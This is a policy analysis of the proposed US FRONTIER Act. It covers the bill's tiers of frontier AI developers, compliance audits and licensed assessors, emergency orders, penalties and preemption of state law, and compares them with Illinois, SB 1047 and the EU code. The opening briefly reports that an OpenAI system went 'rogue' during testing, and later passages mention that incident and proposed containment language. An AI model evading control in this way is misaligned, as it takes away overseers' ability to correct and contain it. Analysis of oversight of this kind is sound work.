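Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, seventeen days after Illinois enacted its audit requirement. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), names four other sponsors, two from each party. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, according to Reuters'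 *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, apparently had that incident in mind when she argued that such events should not be kept secret.

### Which developers the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and Illinois. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months for the developer and its affiliates.

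| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | None |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

All three tiers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

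The lower tier's revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, so whether a developer needs a compliance audit will usually depend on its spending. A well-funded laboratory could therefore need a federal audit long before its annual revenue reached $500 million, the threshold for the Illinois audit.

The upper tier is easier to avoid. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the licensed assessor because it had few sales. He would apply the requirement to any company that meets either threshold. That seems right, since a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales.

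King also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. If better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, that model could fall outside the law. SB 1047 would have let California's agency move the threshold in either direction.

### The two reviews side by side

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
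| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A body licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same |
| Limits the developer may set | Security rules, including bans on notes and copies | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information |
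| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the department licenses an IVO able to take the work |

The audit clause copies most of the Illinois wording, including "substantially complied" and the list of seven things the audit report must contain. It improves on Illinois by giving the auditor an explicit right to interview staff and examine systems. But the audit would cover only the framework, whereas an Illinois auditor must also check the developer's reports on new models.

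A very large developer that promised only the short biology quiz from the Illinois example would again pass its compliance audit. But the IVO would have to consider whether the quiz could detect a model that helps people make biological weapons. If the quiz could not, and the risk was therefore too high, the IVO would have to report the weakness and recommend a better test.

The bill would also give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop developers from promising very little. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that frameworks must meet those requirements. But the section that requires developers to have a framework does not mention them, and the penalties are for violating that section. A court might read the two sections together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

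### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

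Applying the test literally requires a calculation. Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion of benefits, and the only possible catastrophe is an engineered disease that would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of the disaster is below 0.2 percent ($20 billion divided by $10 trillion).

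An assessor who estimated the chance at 0.1 percent would pass the model, while one who estimated it at 0.3 percent would fail it. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. METR and Anthropic could not agree even on whether the evidence supported calling the risk from automated research very low.

The benefits are not much easier to estimate. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to subtract benefits that people would get anyway from a rival's model. Firms that test models for biological risk have no particular skill in forecasting economic value, and they would depend heavily on figures from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

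Even with perfect numbers, the test would allow some odd results:

- A more useful model could be more dangerous. If the benefits in the example were $200 billion, the model would pass with a chance of disaster just under 2 percent.
- A developer could pass without adopting a cheap safeguard. If the chance was 0.1 percent and a $10 million filter would halve it, the filter would prevent $5 billion of expected losses. But the benefits would already outweigh the risk, so the IVO would have no clear basis for calling the filter necessary. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably have required it.

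There is still a case for the test. Every useful model carries some risk, so an assessor needs a way to decide how much is tolerable. And King argues that technical standards written into the statute would soon become outdated.

In practice, IVOs would probably not do the calculation for each model. To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and the department would have to find every element adequate. A plan might require that hired experts fail to get past a model's biological safeguards in 200 hours of trying. An IVO could apply that rule to each model, and the department would have done most of the weighing when it approved the plan.

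This seems workable, but IVOs could use different methods, as in California, and a developer could hire the one with the easiest tests. The department's minimum requirements for assessments would limit the differences. The bill also relies on methods that someone still has to develop. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation also included third-party audits, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's main requirements relied on methodologies that "do not yet exist".

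### How an assessor would get and lose a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and have 180 days to write the rules. An applicant's plan would have to cover its methods and how it would keep them current, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would follow up on its recommendations. The applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

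That last condition could be hard to meet. Only very large developers would need an IVO, and they would presumably pay for it, so an IVO might get much of its income from a few AI companies. The bill bans compliance auditors' fees from depending on the audit's result, but it leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

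- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change had compromised its independence;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its duties under the act;
- models it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation.

An IVO could defend itself against the last finding by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives an IVO a strong reason not to pass a dangerous model, but it might also lead an IVO to report and recommend fixes for every conceivable weakness to protect its licence. The developer would then have trouble telling which weaknesses mattered.

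The threat of revocation matters more because the bill would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

King expects the licences to create a competitive market, an idea that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 as "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. King thinks no developer would want an assessor known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but developers might not want a strict one either, so most of the pressure for rigour would have to come from the department. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, also welcomed the bill.

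The department has no deadline for issuing the first licence. If no applicant qualified, very large developers would never have to get an assessment. Even if one did, the first report could be two or three years away. For example, if the bill became law in January 2027 and the department licensed the first IVO a year later, developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

### From the assessment report to an emergency order

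Once assessments began, they would move much faster than Illinois audits. The IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a finished report. The IVO could still show the developer a draft beforehand, since the bill does not forbid it.

After receiving the report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would carry out the recommendations. Within another seven days, the IVO would give its opinion on whether those actions were adequate. The developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. By the same date, it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It would not have to publish the opinion, so the public could learn that an IVO had found a weakness without learning whether the IVO was satisfied with the response.

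Officials could get the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looked too broad.

If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, an IVO would have to report this within seven days, without waiting for its next regular report. This might happen if a model turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested, or if a developer loosened its framework. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

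If the IVO concluded that a model's inadequate mitigation posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding.

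The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at that hearing. A federal court in Washington could later review a final order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

The definition of imminent risk is loose. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model that carried a material risk today, and IVOs would have to make far more referrals. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but an IVO would have to decide within 72 hours, possibly without knowing which reading was right.

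The bill would also bar all other federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders.

### What a developer could be penalised for

Most other violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. If a developer's framework required a biological test before release and the company ran it two weeks late, the maximum penalty could be $14 million. In Illinois, it would be $1 million for a first violation. Skipping an audit for a year could cost up to $365 million, which would discourage developers from skipping one to avoid a bad report. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could sue.

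For the IVO assessment, however, the penalties cover process and not results. A very large developer could face penalties for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline for a response, failing to publish a report, or misrepresenting the findings. The bill does not directly require the developer to achieve acceptable mitigation, and it does not clearly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

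Suppose the IVO finds a model's biological safeguards too weak. The developer replies on time that it will make minor changes, and the IVO calls them inadequate. The developer has arguably broken no rule. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order if the risk counted as imminent. But outside an emergency, the Act gives no one the power to make the company strengthen its safeguards.

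The Under Secretary might be able to require developers to act on an IVO's findings, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so a developer would probably challenge any attempt to use it this way. The bill's most important weakness is that it calls for a difficult judgement about adequacy without clearly requiring the developer to act on it. Congress could require the developer either to adopt each recommendation or to convince the Under Secretary that another measure would work as well.

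The Act also has a smaller drafting problem. Its list of punishable breaches includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer has no way to violate, and leaves out the duties to keep records and to give officials the unredacted report.

### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in early June. The 269-page draft would have required audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also covered topics such as workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

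| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier safety and many other AI policies | Frontier safety only |
| State laws displaced | Laws on the development of AI models | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside review and incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body | Part of the IVO system, with $100 million a year | No role |

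Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, drew most of the opposition. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, and Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes a safety group complaining that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

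The July bill won over some of these critics. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now at Encode, considered it "meaningfully better" than the draft.

The preemption clause in the July bill covers fewer subjects than the one in the draft, and King presents it as a narrower version. But those subjects include audits, and the clause no longer has a three-year limit. The July bill is therefore arguably worse than the draft for a state that wants to require audits.

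### Preemption and the Illinois audit

The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. The bill does not define "new". If "new" means adopted after the federal act, Illinois could keep its audit. If it means additional to the federal requirements, Illinois could enforce only the parts of its audit that match them. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the clause's targets, so the sponsors want it to reach further. A court would give more weight to the text than to a summary, so Congress should name those laws in the bill if it means to displace them.

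If the federal bill did preempt the Illinois audit requirement, some companies would not have to be audited at all. A company with $2 billion of annual revenue that trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The preemption clause would still exempt it from the Illinois audit, because the clause covers AI developers of every size.

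The clause could also leave a gap before federal audits begin. It has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, a year before the first federal compliance audits. If the bill became law in mid-2027, Illinois could not enforce the audits it requires from January 2028, and federal audits would not begin until mid-2028.

In California, the laws on registering and designating auditors would probably survive, because they regulate auditors and not developers. AB 1 probably would not, because it would place state evaluators inside AI companies. A state could apparently still require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe, but could not require anyone outside the company to check that they do. The duty of care would be allowed because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

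King argues that without preemption, companies would face duplicate reports or contradictory rules. Two annual audits against slightly different standards would be wasteful, but states can avoid that duplication without losing the power to require more. Illinois, for example, already lets a developer rely on an equivalent federal audit.

The Trump administration wants to restrict the states more than the bill does. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House framework that would have Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development, because it is inherently interstate and affects national security, but that they could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The administration might therefore ask for broader preemption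 in exchange for accepting the audits.

### OpenAI's partial endorsement

OpenAI's June blueprint used the term "reverse federalism" for its plan to turn similar state laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, into a national standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described the three states as moving towards a common baseline.

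OpenAI became more specific in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules. He wrote that OpenAI would prefer independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement because federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including California's two laws on auditors and an audit requirement under consideration in Massachusetts. The statement did not name the FRONTIER Act.

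Six days later, at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane endorsed the bill's proposal for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill and had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The headline is a little misleading because both reviews would cover how a company manages risk as well as its models.

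The endorsement is still significant because OpenAI would presumably be among the first companies to need an IVO. OpenAI would also benefit from one national standard. Supporting the audits in principle does not commit the company to strict ones, and a harder test of its support would be whether it backed a duty to carry out an assessor's recommendations.

### The bill's prospects in December 2026

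The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September, and the bill had apparently not advanced by early December.

The bill's supporters tried to advance it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider amendments in September and to add language on containing AI systems in response to the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer then led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

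If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will control both chambers, and argues that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The new majority may want to leave states more room to regulate, while the White House wants to leave them less, so the preemption clause could be harder to agree on than the audits.

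## What happens after a bad finding: reporting, record-keeping and penalties compared

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under every law and bill releases a new model on 1 March. Its framework requires a full assessment of catastrophic risk before any release, but staff have not done one. The launch documents summarise the previous model's assessment and imply that it covers the new one. Staff finish the assessment on 31 March, thirty days late, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The model harms nobody. In September an auditor notices that the assessment is dated after the release.

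### Who would learn of the breach

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General might have learned of the problem before the auditor did. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a senior officer to sign a compliance statement, including the outcome of the pre-release assessment, within 30 days of a model's first release. By 31 March, the officer would have had to disclose the problem or sign a misleading statement. If the officer hid the problem, the auditor would have had to list it as noncompliance, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full report.

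Under the EU code, the September finding would probably appear only in the company's own framework assessment. But the AI Office might notice the problem much earlier, in the Model Report due at launch. That report includes samples from each relevant evaluation, and the code lets the AI Office ask for more, so the company would find it harder to present old results as current there than in a public summary.

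Someone inside the company could also report the breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower channel and complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on the models. The AI Office can also demand records. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

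In Illinois, the auditor would give its report to the developer. If it did so on 1 November, the public and the state would get a redacted copy by 1 December, nine months after the launch. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act would follow the same timetable, but the bill's redaction clause would also require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The audit clause provides for officials to get only a redacted report, so the U.S. House of Representatives should make clear that the department gets both.

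The licensed assessor, or IVO, would tell officials about the breach directly. If its report were due on 1 July, they would learn of the breach four months after the launch. The bill requires the IVO to report on adequacy but does not clearly require it to report breaches of the framework. However, the developer's follow-up report must summarise the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, so the IVO would presumably have to form a view.

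| | First to receive the finding | What the government receives | Penalty for the missing assessment | Penalty for skipping the review | Penalty for the misleading launch documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer | Redacted report, with no deadline; full report on request | None without harm or imminent danger | None without harm or imminent danger | None without harm or imminent danger |
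| EU code and AI Act | Developer | Model Report at launch; other records on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No outside audit required | Same maximum, but apparently only for answers to a formal request |
| Illinois | Developer | Redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Developer | Redacted report within 30 days; apparently a full copy too | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, if the developer knew |
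| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Developer and government together | Full report | As for the compliance audit | Up to $1 million a day | As for the compliance audit; also covers false follow-up reports |

The Illinois figures are for a first violation. Each later one can cost up to $3 million.

### Differences that would change the outcome

The lack of harm would have mattered most under SB 1047, where the developer would have escaped a civil penalty for all three failures. The other regimes could punish it for the missing assessment alone. Under SB 1047, the auditor could still have faced a penalty for knowingly leaving the breach out of its report.

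The launch documents could create more legal risk for the developer in Illinois than under the federal bill. Illinois bans misleading statements about a developer's compliance wherever the developer makes them. The federal ban covers only the report a developer must publish with each model. If the company had made its claim only in a blog post, the federal ban would not apply, although general consumer protection law might.

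The AI Act's fine for misleading information seems to apply only to answers to formal requests, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions such information in the same clause as a failure to comply with a request. A misleading Model Report, sent under a voluntary code, may therefore carry no fine of its own. The AI Office could formally request the same information, and the company would then risk a fine if its answer was misleading.

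If the assessment were still missing in September, the power to order it would matter more than the fine. The federal bill would allow a court to order compliance. The Commission can ask a provider to act and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Illinois act mentions only a civil penalty. The state's Attorney General might find a basis for a court order in other state law, but otherwise could only threaten further penalties of up to $3 million.

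The IVO could refer violations to the federal Attorney General, but only violations of the section on IVO assessments. The duty to follow a framework is in the previous section, so the IVO could not refer breaches of it. The Attorney General would still receive a redacted copy of the IVO's report and could request the full one, so this gap probably matters little as long as someone reads the reports.

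### What thirty days could cost

Anthropic is a useful yardstick because its revenue is public. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day. For a company of that size, the maximum penalties for the thirty-day breach would be:

- Illinois: $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue. The length of the breach makes no difference to the cap. If a court counted the misleading statement and the defective launch report as two later violations, the total could reach $7 million, or just under an hour of revenue.
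- FRONTIER Act: $30 million for the missing assessment alone, or about four hours of revenue.
- AI Act: about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue, if annual turnover were four times the quarterly figure.

SB 1047 would have set no penalty in this case. If the model had caused harm and its training had used $1 billion of computing power, the cap for a first violation would have been $100 million, or about thirteen hours of revenue.

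These figures are maximums, and a regulator or court would probably impose less for a harmless first breach. Even the American maximums might not deter a company from launching early. If releasing the model a month sooner raised revenue by 1 percent, the company would take in an extra $55 million. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, that is more than either American penalty, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum would far exceed the gain.

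The comparison comes out differently for a small developer because the federal penalty does not depend on revenue. For a thirty-day breach, it exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any company with annual revenue below $1 billion. A research laboratory with annual revenue of $20 million could owe more than it takes in over a year. A court would be unlikely to go that far, but the cap gives judges little guidance because it is trivial for some companies and ruinous for others.

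The federal figure also depends on when the violation ended. The government would argue that the developer broke the law every day it offered the model without the required assessment. The developer would reply that its framework required an assessment before release, so the breach was complete on 1 March and the cap is $1 million. The difference between the two readings is $29 million in this case. The bill does not specify when a missed deadline counts as a continuing violation, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence.

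The maximum European fine depends on when the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, keeps the 3 percent cap and applies it to turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year at that rate would put the cap at about $170 million, roughly a twelfth of the later figure. A slow investigation could therefore greatly increase the maximum fine for a company growing this fast.

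### Auditors' duty to report in finance

Financial regulators have long had to decide what an auditor should do with a bad finding that the client wants to keep quiet. American law gives the company a chance to act first. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an auditor who finds a likely illegal act at a listed company to tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

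The next stage applies only if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken proper remedial action, and the failure would lead the auditor to resign or depart from its standard report. The auditor must then report to the full board, and the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company does not, the auditor must give the SEC that report by the end of the next business day, even if the auditor resigns.

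An AI auditor with the same duty would tell the developer's managers and board about the missing assessment in September. If they corrected the launch documents and the release process, the regulator might not learn of the problem until the annual report came out. If they refused, the auditor would have to report it to the regulator.

A British bank's auditor must tell the supervisor directly about any breach of a regulatory requirement that the auditor reasonably believes may be of material significance to the supervisor. This applies even if the bank is already dealing with the problem. Auditors had a right to make such reports before 1994, when it became a duty after the collapse of the fraudulent Bank of Credit and Commerce International. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995, and its auditors must now promptly report material breaches of the laws that govern a bank's business. Auditors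 who report in good faith do not breach their duty of confidentiality.

Regulators do enforce the British duty, which also covers other financial firms. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC £15 million for failing to promptly report its suspicion that London Capital & Finance, an investment firm, might be involved in fraud. In the United States, auditors have rarely sent reports to the SEC under section 10A. This may be because the conditions are too demanding or because companies usually act on the auditor's concerns before a report is required, and we can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

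Among the AI mandates, only the FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs resemble the British model, because IVOs would have to report directly to the government. The bill's compliance auditors would have no such duty, and auditors in Illinois have none either.

An Illinois auditor might get into trouble for volunteering a bad finding to the state. The Illinois General Assembly let developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors and made no exception for reports to the state. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for safety incidents, which probably excludes an outside auditor. SB 1047's whistleblower protections also covered contractors who assess the risk of critical harm, so its auditors could arguably have reported to the Attorney General and been protected from retaliation.

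The American financial model would suit ordinary breaches of a framework, because most are probably mistakes that a board would want to fix. If a breach creates an immediate danger, waiting for the board makes less sense, and the auditor should tell the regulator at once. Illinois could add both reporting duties, and protect auditors who report in good faith, without changing the rest of its audit.

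### Who keeps the evidence

The auditor might call the missing assessment a material deviation in a draft, then drop that finding from the final report after the developer objects. Someone could discover the change later only if the draft still exists.

American audit firms must keep their working papers (the notes, calculations, correspondence and other records behind an audit) for seven years. The papers must include significant material that conflicts with the auditor's final conclusion. Congress tightened these rules in 2002 after Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the retention rules can face up to ten years in prison. In the EU, auditors of banks and listed companies must keep their papers for at least five years.

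California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep reports and supporting evidence for ten years. The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification organizations and developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years.

Illinois requires the developer to keep the final report but does not require anyone to keep the working papers. The state exempts any working papers it receives from public records requests, but the developer's security rules could leave few papers to send. The federal compliance audit has the same weakness. To protect sensitive details, the papers could stay in a sealed archive in the developer's building that the state can open but neither the developer nor the auditor may alter.

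The EU code has a smaller gap. Companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, but the code doesn't say how long they must keep those records. An email in which a manager approved a release without an assessment might therefore be deleted long before the test descriptions are.

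### Whether publicity and penalties reduce candour

If findings lead to publicity and fines, staff may tell auditors less. They might discuss a problem by phone to avoid creating a record, or send documents through lawyers to try to make them privileged. Managers might also write vaguer frameworks. Homewood and colleagues expected staff to be more open with a reviewer whose findings stay private.

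Aviation offers some support for this view, since people there seem willing to admit errors when doing so protects them. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that they report within ten days. The system has received well over a million reports, many of them about mistakes that no inspector would have seen.

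But the aviation scheme supplements inspections, and it excludes accidents and crimes. An auditor with access to the release log can see that the assessment came late without anyone confessing it. Candour matters more for problems that leave no record, such as a researcher's private doubt that a test works, and where the auditor's access is weak, as in Illinois.

There is little direct evidence from AI. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its safety filters when no American law required an outside audit, and it might have worded its report more cautiously if an admission could have cost it money. But secrecy has drawbacks too. After OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The EU's platform audits show that companies will publish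 bad results when the law requires it, though outsiders cannot tell what the platforms kept from their auditors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audit firms in the United States, uses a compromise that could work for AI. It publishes problems its inspectors find in individual audits, usually without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems in that time. An AI law could similarly have a regulator publish the fact that a developer released a model without the required assessment, but give the developer a fixed period to fix its release process before publishing criticisms of that process.

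It could also reduce penalties for developers that report their own breaches before an auditor finds them. The Illinois act bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and does not explicitly lower it for self-reporting. In the example, a manager who discovered the missing assessment in April would have little financial reason to tell the state. The penalty would be at most $1 million, so the manager would probably worry more about the publicity.

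## Who is fit to audit, who pays them, and who answers for a bad audit

Reporting duties and penalties do little unless the auditor finds the breach and is willing to report it. An auditor may miss a late risk assessment for lack of skill, or notice it and omit it from the report to keep the developer as a client. If someone is later hurt, a court may have to decide whether the auditor should pay damages.

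### Which organisations could do the work

No kind of firm rated by Homewood and colleagues scores high on both AI expertise and experience with compliance reviews.

- The Big Four accounting firms audited the accounts of every company in the S&P 500 in 2017, so they know how to sample records and document findings. The paper doubts that they would want frontier AI work, because the market may be too small and the risk to their reputations too large. The doubt about size looks weaker now that three of them have taken most of the EU's platform audits. Consulting firms have much the same strengths but do fewer structured reviews.
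- Evaluation firms and nonprofits, such as Apollo Research and METR, can judge whether a biological test is any good, but they have small staffs. Their existing ties to developers make access easier and independence harder.
- Specialist AI audit firms have some experience of both, but they mostly examine finished products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) attributes much of this trade to a New York City law of 2021 that requires audits of automated hiring tools. A firm that can tell whether such a tool favours men may know little about biological weapons.
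- Security firms can check how well a developer protects its models, but most know little about other AI risks. One of the best known, Mandiant, belongs to Google. It could hardly audit Google, and OpenAI might not want it to audit OpenAI.
- Law firms are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence. Legal privilege may protect what staff tell them, which encourages candour but could also keep findings from the public.

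An accounting firm with a few hired specialists could probably do most of a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, since it would mainly compare the developer's records with its promises. For an adequacy assessment, the specialists would have to lead, and there are far fewer of them than accountants.

### Registration, accreditation and licensing

A government can check auditors before they start work in several ways, and people often confuse them.

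| Arrangement | What someone checks beforehand | Can an auditor work without it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Little beyond identity and stated methods | No, where the law makes it compulsory | California's registry, due by 2029 |
| Personal certification | Whether an individual has the required training or passed an exam | Usually | Certificates from the Institute of Internal Auditors |
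| Accreditation | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial, judged against set criteria | Depends on the law | SB 1047 as of June 2024 |
| Licensing | Whatever the law makes a condition of the work | No | The assessors in the FRONTIER Act |

Registration lets a state remove bad auditors but does little to keep them out. Accreditation and licensing can keep them out if the official reviewing an application can tell a good auditor from a bad one, which takes the same scarce expertise as auditing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, recommended in 2024 that government work with others to create certifications for AI auditors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

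Strict licensing could also leave developers with only two or three firms to choose from. A regulator could reduce this problem by licensing firms for particular tasks. For example, an accounting firm might qualify for compliance audits immediately, but for adequacy assessments only after hiring people who could do them.

None of these checks shows what a qualified auditor will do when the client dislikes the result. The Indian state of Gujarat certified its environmental auditors for years, and many of them still filed false reports.

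### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules looked strict in other respects. An audit team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences and engineering, and the regulator recertified it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

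Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

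- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
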